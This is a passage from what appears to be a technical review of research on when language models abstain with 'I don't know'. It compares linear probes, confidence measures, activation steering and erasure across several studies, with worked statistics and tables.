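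The prompts showed three worked examples, all with definite answers, and did not offer abstention as an option. Some models still replied "I don't know" to some questions. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' plots of the probe scores, these questions lay further towards the "will be wrong" end than questions the model answered incorrectly. For example, Mistral 7B declined to give the birth year of Victoria, a member of the German royal family. Among the questions it answered correctly, those with the highest scores concerned Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

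The researchers describe this as a strong correlation but report no coefficient or AUROC. They also counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, so the abstentions helped define the end of the direction where they later scored. This cannot fully explain the pattern, because wrong attempts at an answer were in the same class but scored less extremely. Recomputing the direction without the abstentions would show how much of the pattern remains.

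Although abstentions have low scores, a low score does not imply that the model will abstain. For example, Mistral answered one of its lowest-scoring questions, about the wrestler Yokozuna, giving his birth year as 1972 instead of 1966. If the prompt presses for an answer, the model may abstain only in the most extreme cases and answer many other low-scoring questions.

*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) comes closer to testing answerability itself. Du and Hu wrote pairs of maths and code prompts, one possible and the other breaking a formal rule. For example, one impossible prompt asks for cot(−540°), which is undefined, but a model may reply that it is 0. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated possible from impossible prompts with an average AUROC of 0.939.

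They then computed another direction from impossible prompts alone, which holds answerability fixed. It contrasts prompts on which the model's reply recognised the problem with those that the model answered anyway. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, averaged 0.40 across three models and both subjects, ranging from 0.16 to 0.59. In a space of thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions usually have a cosine very close to 0.

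The positive cosine suggests that replies recognising the problem tended to follow hidden states further towards the impossible side. The forum study found the opposite pattern. The link is only partial, though noise may have weakened it, because each behavioural direction comes from a limited number of replies and a language model helped label them. Du and Hu do not report how accurately the impossibility score predicts individual replies, so their result is better evidence for the sign of the relationship than for its size.

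### Reasoning models on unanswerable maths problems

The models above mostly answer immediately. Reasoning models first write out a long chain of intermediate steps, which gives them more opportunity to notice that a problem cannot be solved. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Three were "distilled" models, trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, and two belonged to the Qwen3 family.

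The main test used 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems from SUM. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or had no solution. A reply counted as unfinished if it reached no conclusion within 10,000 tokens. The table shows how well a probe separated the two kinds of problem and what the models did with the unanswerable ones.

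| Model | Probe AUROC | Abstained | Invented an answer | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.879 | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.912 | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.908 | 37.0% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.925 | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.936 | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

The models abstained less often than the probes' accuracy would suggest, but in most of the failures they did not invent an answer. They often repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, sometimes restating that the problem might lack information. In these cases they had not decided to answer, and a larger token limit might have changed the abstention rates.

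On UMWP, a set of easier word problems, the Qwen3 models abstained on 80% and 82% of the unanswerable problems. The distilled models abstained on 31% to 50%, and most of their failures were invented answers. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the models declined answerable problems, but their accuracy figures set an upper limit. Qwen3-14B solved 94.3% of the answerable problems, so it can have declined at most 5.7%, and its abstention rate was at least 76 points higher on unanswerable problems than on answerable ones. The same calculation gives a difference of at least 8 points for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Abstention on UMWP therefore depended on answerability, strongly in the Qwen3 models.

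Models with more accurate probes also tended to abstain more. On UMWP, ranking the five models by probe AUROC gives the same order as ranking them by abstention rate, and on SUM only one adjacent pair is swapped. This is weak evidence because there are only five models, and a more capable model may be better both at representing the problem and at following the instruction to abstain. It also does not show that the probe predicts which problems a given model will decline.

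The probe also had more information than a probe on the question alone, because Liu and colleagues applied it to the outputs of the attention layers at many tokens of the model's reasoning and averaged the results. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed, exceeding 80% by the end in most models. By then the model may have written that the problem lacks enough information, and the probe could be detecting that statement.

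The researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer, to see whether the models could recognise the flaw in problems they had failed to decline. The models answered "I don't know" at least once in more than half of the unfinished cases, and in a smaller share of the cases that ended in an invented answer. They could often explain the flaw as well. But a model interrupted many times has many chances to abstain, and the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable. These rates are hard to interpret without the same test on answerable problems.

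On SUM, the researchers asked the models for an answer partway through their reasoning, when the probe's score crossed the threshold for calling a problem unanswerable. The models wrote "I don't know" in 25% to 58% of these cases, so the probe's verdict did not reliably predict abstention.

When the probe's score crosses the threshold, the proposed remedy adds an instruction to stop and write "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on missing information. This raised abstention on SUM to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than 3 points. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports no benefit in a separate test on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, where abstention accuracy was 0.792 with the remedy and 0.794 without it. The original prompt in that test already told the model to stop when it found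 information missing, so the added instruction may have been largely redundant.

### Why the results differ

The studies probe different signals. When a model says "I don't know" to a trivia question, the question has an answer but the model doesn't know it, so a correctness direction should be closer to the model's reason for abstaining than an answerability direction. If Llama abstains on SelfAware mostly because it doesn't know the answer, a probe can separate answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly and still fail to predict when Llama abstains.

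The questions also differ in whether they allow a reasonable reply. A maths problem with a missing quantity cannot be solved, but a SelfAware question about the future or the nature of mathematics can still be discussed sensibly at length. A model may therefore represent such a question as having no settled answer and still respond with informed speculation instead of abstaining.

Prompts probably account for much of the rest. Liu and colleagues explicitly invited abstention and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues discouraged it, while the forum post does not specify whether its prompt mentioned abstaining. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained 82% of the time on a different set of prompts, compared with 24.4% on SelfAware's unanswerable questions in the forum study. Both the questions and the instructions may have contributed to that difference. When Wagner asked Llama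 3.1 8B for its P(IK) on SelfAware, the estimates separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81. The model can therefore express much of this information when asked, even if its ordinary replies do not reflect it.

The measured abstention rate also depends on how abstention is defined. In the maths experiments, a reply counts as abstention if it contains "I don't know" in the required place or gives a reason why the problem cannot be solved. Du and Hu instead count any reply that recognises that the task is impossible. They found no plain refusals in the replies to the 50 impossible prompts they examined for each model and subject, so a judge that looked only for refusals would have recorded an abstention rate of zero on those replies.

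Finally, whether a model abstains also depends on how strongly it favours a particular answer, which an answerability score does not measure. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) sampled five extra answers to each PopQA question from three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They called an error confident if at least four of the samples repeated the model's wrong answer, and uncertain if at most two did, provided that none of the answers was correct. Pushing the hidden state towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on the uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on the confident ones.

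## Controlled experiments on whether models use their confidence to abstain

Sadeghi and Becker's result suggests that models abstain less when they strongly favour one answer, but it does not show that confidence normally determines whether they abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They measured models' confidence, then altered it, and finally told the models how confident they had to be to answer. These experiments are the strongest evidence that an internal signal affects abstention, although the signal is confidence in an answer rather than answerability.

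### The four phases

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Kumaran and colleagues turned them into multiple-choice questions by adding three wrong options to each correct answer. They used 1,000 questions for the experiment and another 1,000 to calibrate the models' confidence.

In Phase 1, the model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice and rescaled it to match how often the model was right, by dividing the logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The constant for GPT-4o was 4.1, so its raw probabilities were far too extreme. The rescaled probability, called calibrated confidence, is a form of output confidence. It can't reflect a decision to abstain, because the model couldn't abstain in this phase.

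Phase 2 used the same questions but added abstention as a fifth option. Phase 3 used the Phase 2 prompt, with steering applied to the model's hidden states. The Phase 4 prompt instructed the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold.

The Phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, but every question had one. The experiment can therefore show which answerable questions a model declines to answer, but not whether it would decline more often if the correct option were missing.

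### Confidence and free abstention

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in Phase 1, when it had to choose an answer. In Phase 2, when it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, a small gain for so many abstentions. If it gave the same answers to the rest in both phases, it had correctly answered about 60% of the questions it later declined.

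Kumaran and colleagues modelled the decision with a logistic regression:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)

Here σ is the same logistic function that turns a probe's score into a probability. Confidence is the calibrated confidence from Phase 1. Difficulty is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, with the options in a different order each run. A higher value therefore means an easier question.

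The slope β_C measures how strongly abstention depends on confidence, and is zero if confidence has no effect. The intercept β₀ measures the model's general tendency to abstain, since a higher β₀ makes abstention more likely at every level of confidence. Together they determine the indifference point, the confidence at which the model abstains half the time.

With confidence as the only predictor of abstention, GPT-4o's slope was −4.87. When the model is about equally likely to answer or abstain, an extra 0.1 of confidence therefore lowers the probability of abstention by about 12 percentage points.

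Kumaran and colleagues put the indifference point at about 77%. This agrees with their full regression, which includes difficulty and other properties of the question and has a slope of −5.26. With those other predictors at their average values, a confidence of 0.5 gives

P(abstain) = σ(4.03 − 5.26 × 0.5) = σ(1.40) ≈ 0.80

and a confidence of 0.9 gives σ(−0.70) ≈ 0.33. The regression on confidence alone has an intercept of 2.75, which puts the indifference point at 56% and the two probabilities at 0.58 and 0.16. Both regressions describe the same 1,000 decisions, so they should not differ this much. The slope is similar in both, but GPT-4o's exact indifference point is uncertain.

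Despite the steep slope, GPT-4o's confidence poorly predicted whether it would answer or abstain on individual questions. The pseudo-R² was 0.106, where 0 means no better than guessing the overall abstention rate for every question and 1 means perfect prediction. Guessing the overall rate assigns GPT-4o's actual decisions a geometric mean probability of about 50%, and using its confidence raises this to 54%.

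The other predictors were much weaker on their own, with pseudo-R² values of 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for a summary of the question's meaning, and 0.005 for how closely Wikipedia text matched the question. But the summary of meaning kept only 23% of the variation in the original representation, so it may have missed features of the questions that affect abstention. In Gemma 3 27B, these three predictors together reached 0.084, and adding calibrated confidence raised this to 0.143, so confidence was much less dominant than in GPT-4o.

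The table compares the four models. GPT-4o's slope comes from its full regression, and the others come from regressions on confidence and difficulty.

| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 | Slope | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | −5.46 | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | −5.26 | 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | −4.51 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | −5.57 | 38% |

The slopes are similar, meaning the models depend on confidence to a similar degree, but the indifference points differ. At a confidence of 0.6 and average difficulty, the regressions predict that DeepSeek will abstain 68% of the time and Gemma 23%. Predicting whether a model will abstain therefore requires knowing both its confidence and how readily it abstains.

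Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Its abstentions might depend on confidence as much as the other models' do, but with a very low indifference point, or they might not depend on confidence at all. The exclusion matters because one would expect the largest gap between internal signals and behaviour in a model that rarely abstains. The finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstained fairly often.

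### Steering the model's confidence

Phase 3 required access to hidden states, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They took questions that the model had answered correctly under the Phase 2 prompt and measured the margin between the probabilities of its best option and of abstaining. For the steering direction, they used the difference between the mean hidden states for 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one. They added this direction, or its reverse, at the last token of the prompt while the model processed 500 other questions.

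Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. At the greatest steering strength, averaged over layers 30 to 40, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. General disruption of the model would probably not produce these opposite effects, but Kumaran and colleagues do not report a comparison with random directions of the same size.

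A bigger problem is that the direction is derived from the margin between answering and abstaining. The model abstains when the abstention option has the highest probability, so the direction may encode a tendency to abstain as well as low confidence.

The abstention rates can't separate the two, because in the logistic model, adding the same amount to confidence on every question has the same effect as changing the intercept. Steering did little to help the model choose which questions to decline. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7% when it answered 93% of all questions and 59.2% when it answered only 33.5%.

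Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They considered whether steering acts by moving probability from abstention to the real options or by changing the model's policy, meaning how likely it is to abstain at a given level of confidence.

One unit of steering strength lowered the log-odds of abstention by 0.82 in total. It also moved a net 0.11 of probability from abstention to the real options, and a full unit of this shift lowered the log-odds by 5.15. Multiplying these two numbers gives a reduction of about 0.55 through confidence, or 67.1% of the total. The same calculation attributes 26.2% to the change in policy. The remaining effect does not exactly equal the rest of the total, because effects in a logistic model do not add up exactly. Adjusting for difficulty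 raised the share through confidence to 71.0%.

However, the 67.1% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining. The model's original margin and the shift in probability together determine whether abstention is the most probable option. The analysis would therefore attribute much of the effect to "confidence" even if steering had acted directly on the tendency to abstain.

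Kumaran's follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, uses a direction less closely tied to abstention. Kumaran recorded hidden states in Gemma 4 31B just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining. To find the direction, he compared the hidden states for the 100 answers that the model later rated most confidently with those for the 100 it rated least confidently. He then removed the part that this direction shared with a similar one for calibrated confidence.

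Steering towards low confidence along this direction increased abstention. Steering the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time without steering. Steering along the part of the calibrated-confidence direction not shared with stated confidence also changed abstention. These results make it more plausible that confidence causally affects abstention, though they come from one model and the same lead researcher.

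### Instructed thresholds

In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues varied the stated threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but Gemma did so reliably only after the researchers reworded the prompt.

GPT-4o's decisions also depended on its confidence in each answer. The threshold alone predicted the decisions with a pseudo-R² of 0.105, and adding confidence from Phase 1, when the model could not yet abstain, raised this to 0.241. Confidence and the threshold had effects of similar size, while the question's difficulty and other properties added little. This is good evidence that Phase 1 confidence still affects the decision when the threshold changes.

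The models did not follow the instruction exactly. A model that is 80% confident in its answer should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold reaches 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. Part of this error may come from the measurement, since calibrated confidence may differ from the confidence estimate the prompt asked the model to make.

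Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less flexibility in ten other models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Instead of stating a threshold, their prompts gave the model one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. If the model's confidence is c, its expected score from answering is

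c − λ(1 − c)

This is positive only when c is above λ/(1 + λ). The model should answer only if its confidence is above 91% when the penalty is 10 points, and above 99% when it is 100 points.

The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty. Wang and colleagues checked whether each decision was optimal given the model's own stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, between 12% and 62% of decisions were optimal for penalties of 10 or more. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest share when it reasoned before answering. Its average stated confidence was 76%, so it should usually have abstained. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

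The researchers then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves. This improved every model's average score at the high penalties, but all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. The models were often so overconfident that even a perfect rule for using their confidence would have let through too many wrong answers.

The two experiments may have produced different results because they set the threshold differently. Kumaran and colleagues told the model the threshold and listed abstention as one of the numbered options, while Wang and colleagues had the model work out the threshold from the penalty. The penalty experiment tests whether a model changes its threshold, so a model could fail this test and still use confidence to choose the few questions it declines. The experiment also measured only stated confidence, and the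 decision to abstain may depend on a different signal.

### Stated confidence as a predictor

After Phase 1, Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was in its answer. These ratings were worse than calibrated confidence at separating correct from wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. But adding them to calibrated confidence and the properties of the question improved the prediction of Phase 2 abstention in all four models, raising the pseudo-R² by 0.035 to 0.064. The pseudo-R² with all these predictors was still only 0.155 to 0.233, which left much of the variation in abstention unexplained.

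A model might use its stated confidence to decide when to abstain simply because stated confidence contains information about correctness that calibrated confidence lacks. Kumaran's follow-up tested this on four models without step-by-step reasoning. It subtracted the part of stated confidence that calibrated confidence could predict, then used the remainder to predict both abstention and correctness. The median AUROC was 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, which is about chance, so the remainder contained almost no information about whether the answer was right.

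When four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, were asked whether to commit to their answers on four tests, they withdrew wrong answers more often than correct ones on every test, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.16.

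Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had models play a game in which they could answer a question or delegate it. He designed the game to discourage models from judging a question's difficulty by its surface features. After he controlled for such features, the entropy of a model's original answer probabilities was in most cases more closely related to its decisions than to its stated confidence. This is independent but correlational evidence of a link between output confidence and abstention.

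### Hidden states that predict abstention

Kumaran and colleagues also probed Gemma 3 27B at the last token of the Phase 1 prompt, when the model had read the question and options but had not yet answered. Calibrated and stated confidence together predicted whether it would abstain in Phase 2 with an AUROC of 0.72. After the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence, the signal remaining in the hidden states still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when they also controlled for the probabilities of all four options.

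A probe can therefore add predictive information beyond output confidence, which is one requirement for showing that its verdict is useful. But this signal was selected because it predicts abstention, and Kumaran and colleagues do not know what it represents. A probe for correctness was much less useful. It separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, and after the researchers controlled for the two kinds of confidence, its score predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance. An answerability probe may also add little beyond confidence, but the experiment could not test one because every question was answerable.

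The follow-up found a much stronger signal in Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered. Probes at this position predicted whether the model would later withdraw its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. The model had not yet seen the prompt offering it the chance to abstain, so the withdrawal probe was not simply detecting a decision the model had already written down.

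At the last token of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROC for predicting whether it would later abstain was only 0.68. Much of the predictive signal therefore appeared after the model had chosen an answer, too late for an answerability probe that reads the hidden state before the reply. This may be partly because the model always had to answer before deciding whether to abstain. In an ordinary conversation, a model that abstains usually does so without first writing an answer, so the signal may have to appear earlier.

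## What happens when hidden states are changed

A probe may predict abstention well from information that doesn't affect whether the model abstains. Suppose a model's final hidden state has two entries. The first is higher for unanswerable questions, so a probe can detect answerability from it, but the margin between answering and abstaining depends only on the second. The probe could then classify every question correctly even if answerability had no influence on the reply.

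Different probes can produce contradictory rankings from the same hidden states. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong answers by Qwen3 8B to hard maths problems. In some, a single step had made the right answer unreachable, while in others another attempt could still have succeeded. One probe for correctness gave the first kind of error the higher score in 76% of pairs, but a probe trained differently on the same layers did so in only 40%. Finding a ranking with a probe is therefore not enough to show that it guides the model.

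Erasure and steering are two ways to test whether a model uses a signal. Erasure removes the signal from the hidden state. If the model then becomes worse at choosing which questions to decline, it was probably relying on that signal. Steering adds the signal's direction to the hidden state to see whether the model abstains more often. Both tests can mislead. Later layers may rebuild an erased signal from the question, and steering with a large enough change may alter the reply through a route that the model does not normally use.

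### Erasing answerability

Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) ran an erasure test on Flan-UL2 with SQuAD 2.0. They used the method from *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), which changes hidden states as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can recover the label. They fitted it to the last-layer hidden states of the training questions, then applied it to the test questions at the first token of the reply.

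Erasing the signal at the last layer is a weak test, whatever its outcome. The first-token margin between answering and abstaining is a weighted sum of that layer's hidden state. The method makes the average hidden state the same for answerable and unanswerable questions, at least on the training set, so the average margin must be the same too. Some loss of selectivity therefore follows almost automatically from the math, and would not show that the model computes whether a question is answerable and uses the result to answer or abstain. Erasing the signal in a middle layer would be more informative, because the later layers might not depend on it.

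### A direction chosen for its effect

Lavi and colleagues used steering to choose their mean-difference direction v as well as to test it. They scored each candidate by the log-odds of the token "un" after adding it to the hidden state:

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of "un". Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, raises the log-odds from −2.2 to 0. They kept the candidate with the highest average.

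The strength of the chosen direction was then varied from −2 to 2, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the replies were abstentions. At strength 2, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones, averaged across datasets. At strength −2, they abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction can control how often a model abstains, but the gap between the two rates was only 1.6 percentage points at strength 2 and 17.4 at strength −2. Used as a classifier, the same direction correctly identified 82% to 84% of the unanswerable questions. Steering adds the same vector for every question, so that vector carries no information about which questions to decline.

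The size of the push also matters. Adding v once moves the average hidden state for answerable questions onto the average for unanswerable ones. Lavi and colleagues describe their strengths as multiples of a direction scaled to length one, but this scaling seems unlikely for Gemma 3 12B. Sadeghi and Becker found that hidden states near the middle of that model are about 40,000 units long, so a push of 2 units should do almost nothing. If the strengths are instead multiples of v, a strength of 2 is a push of twice the distance between the two averages.

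Pushing hidden states by exactly one gap would be a fairer test of whether the model normally uses the direction. If it does, the model should abstain on answerable questions pushed by that amount about as often as on real unanswerable ones. More frequent abstention would suggest that the direction also carries something else, such as a general tendency to decline.

### Why the best probe may steer badly

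The direction that best separates two classes is usually not the direction along which their averages differ. Let Δμ be the difference between the class averages, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the hidden state varies within a class and how the entries vary together. Along a direction w, the gap between the averages is w·Δμ and the variance within each class is wᵀΣw. The Fisher discriminant is the direction that makes the gap as large as possible relative to the spread:

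J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw ∝ Δμ, so

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, no score has a higher AUROC than the discriminant. The discriminant equals the mean difference only in special cases, such as when all entries vary equally and independently.

Take a hidden state with two entries, each with variance 1 within a class, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The class averages differ by 1 in the first entry and not at all in the second, so Δμ = (1, 0). The discriminant is

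Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

which points along (1, −0.9). The second entry says nothing about the class on its own, but it shows how much of the first entry is noise. Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry cuts the variance within each class from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the gap between the averages at 1. The AUROC is

Φ(1 / √(2 × 0.19)) = Φ(1.62) ≈ 0.95

compared with Φ(1 / √2) ≈ 0.76 for the mean difference. The cosine between the two directions is 1/√1.81, or 0.74.

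One can also move gradually between them by adding a constant λ to each variance before inverting the matrix:

| λ | Direction | AUROC | Cosine with Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Suppose that the reply depends only on how far the hidden state moves along Δμ. A push along the best probe would then have 74% of the effect of an equally long push along Δμ. The rest of the push would raise the first entry and lower the second. In this example the two entries normally rise and fall together, so the push would produce a combination that rarely occurs in the model.

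The supposition may be false, because the later layers might compute the discriminant themselves. The best probe would then also be the most effective direction in which to move the hidden state a given distance. Mathematically, the two directions can differ, but only an experiment can show which one a model responds to.

In the same example, erasing the component along (1, −0.9) leaves some class information, and a probe on what remains still has an AUROC of 0.63. Belrose and colleagues' method avoids this by measuring along the discriminant and subtracting along Δμ. If the overall average is zero, it turns the state (h₁, h₂) into (0.9h₂, h₂). The first entry is then the best prediction of h₁ from h₂, and the classes have the same average.

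### Truthfulness and sentiment

Sadeghi and Becker measured probing and steering along the whole path between the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The hidden states have thousands of entries, more than the number of examples, so Σ has no inverse and they always added some λ, set as a multiple of the average variance per entry. A stronger push affects everything the model writes, so they compared directions at push strengths that had the same side effect, measured as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences.

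The truthfulness probe had to separate true from false answers to questions about common misconceptions, and the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer. The sentiment probe had to separate positive from negative reviews, and steering had to shift the model towards positive words.

The best probes had a λ close to the average variance and AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89. The best directions for steering instead had a λ of 10 to 316 times the average variance, which made them much closer to the mean difference. This held for both concepts in all three models, and in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and depth when the comparison was repeated at ten depths.

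For truthfulness, pushing hidden states along a direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of pushing them along the mean difference, Δμ. The probe direction's cosine with Δμ was only 0.25 to 0.46 across both concepts, but it disturbed neutral text less, so the researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. If only movement along Δμ mattered, the probe direction would have 33% to 38% of the mean difference's effect. This prediction was fairly accurate for Llama and Qwen but underestimated the effect in Gemma by about half.

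For sentiment, a direction with λ equal to the average variance had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect when the probe and the steering prompt used the same text. Sentiment had seemed to be an exception in an earlier test, where the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference and directions between the two did 27% to 56% better. In that test, the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished sentence. With matched text, the advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

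These results apply to directions computed by formula. A logistic probe trained on few examples can learn a different direction, so how well that direction steers the model has to be measured separately.

### Steering towards "unknown"

Sadeghi and Becker's PopQA result is based on their third concept, "unknown". Each model answered 4,000 questions and could reply "I don't know". A question counted as "unknown" if neither the main answer nor any of the five samples was correct.

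The models abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions, so abstentions made up most of the "unknown" class: 82% in Llama, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma. The mean difference mostly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. As with Kumaran and colleagues' confidence direction, a direction derived largely from abstention can, unsurprisingly, change abstention. A direction computed from wrong answers alone would be a cleaner test, but Sadeghi and Becker did not compute one.

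The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the abstention rate for different kinds of answer. Confident errors are again those the model repeated in at least four of the five samples.

| Original answer and direction added | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error, "unknown" | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain error, random | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident error, "unknown" | +5 | +4 | +2 |
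| Correct answer, "unknown" | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Pushing hidden states along the direction has a much larger effect than a random push with the same side effect. But it has little effect on confident errors, and in Llama it removed a larger share of correct answers than of confident errors. This is probably because the push shifts the margin between answering and abstaining by a limited amount, which reverses the decision to answer only when the margin is small. Harder pushes along random directions also changed many more uncertain errors than confident ones.

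Steering rarely helped the models find the right answer. When a model's main answer was wrong but one of its sampled answers was correct, steering produced a correct answer in 11%, 3% and 3% of cases across the three models. Pushing in a random direction did so in 6%, 6% and 9%. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, but the results give no evidence that steering helps a model retrieve a missing fact.

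For this concept, the best probe steered almost as well as the mean difference. It raised abstention on uncertain errors by 28 points in Qwen, compared with 30 for the mean difference, and by 18 points in Gemma, the same as the mean difference. It did clearly worse only in Llama, with 32 points compared with 44. The best probes for "unknown" generally had a higher λ than those for truthfulness, which moves them towards the mean difference. Their labels may also explain part of the result, since a probe trained mainly on abstentions is partly a probe for abstention itself.

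Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering only the questions that the probe flagged, which were those it scored higher than about 90% of correctly answered questions. They counted this as a success if, compared with steering every question, it kept at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and lost at most half as many correct answers. They ran the same test with output confidence in place of the probe, flagging questions with high entropy at the first answer token.

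| Flagged by | Result | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Extra abstentions kept | 65% | 84% | 95% |
| Probe | Cost in correct answers | 33% | 29% | 80% |
| Entropy | Extra abstentions kept | 90% | 76% | 98% |
| Entropy | Cost in correct answers | 46% | 43% | 80% |

The probe passed only in Qwen, and entropy passed only in Llama. Gemma's counts of lost correct answers mean little, because steering every question lost only five and both selective versions lost four. It is fairer to compare selective steering with steering every question more weakly, so that both lose the same number of correct answers. In that comparison, selecting questions with the probe raised abstention on uncertain errors more in all three models: by 29 points instead of 25 in Llama, 25 instead of 12 in Qwen, and 17 instead of 15 in Gemma.

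The probe therefore provides some of the information about individual questions that is missing when every question is steered the same way. But it did not separate uncertain errors from confident ones better than entropy did in any model, and it flagged confident errors less often, so selective steering can do little about them.

Probes for "unknown" also carried over between models better than steering directions did. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions using a linear map fitted between two models' hidden states on neutral text. Translated probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe, while translated mean differences kept 30% to 79% of the steering effect of the model's own mean difference. Qwen's translated mean difference pointed partly against Gemma's own, with a cosine of −0.36, yet it still raised abstention on Gemma's uncertain errors by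 7 points, compared with 1 point for a random direction. Gemma's mean difference must therefore contain a large component that has little to do with abstention.

### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

A model may decline a question because the question is ambiguous, because the model lacks the knowledge to answer, or because an answer could cause harm (a safety refusal). In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) asked whether a single direction in the hidden states underlies all three, working mainly with Qwen3 4B.

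The prompts come in pairs that differ in only one or two phrases. "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" becomes ambiguous without the year. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes a question about missing knowledge when an invented title, "Starlight Reverie", replaces the real one. In the harm pairs, an everyday action replaces the harmful one in a request. A question about who wrote a nonexistent novel has no answer, so the "missing knowledge" direction is closer to answerability than to ignorance of a real fact.

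Each direction was the mean difference over 64 pairs and was tested on 128 new pairs. In the middle layers, adding a direction raised abstention and subtracting it lowered abstention, while random directions had no systematic effect. Adding a direction also made the model decline more of the answerable or harmless prompts. Directions from separately collected datasets had weaker effects, which fits the concern that the mean difference between classes from different sources includes style and topic.

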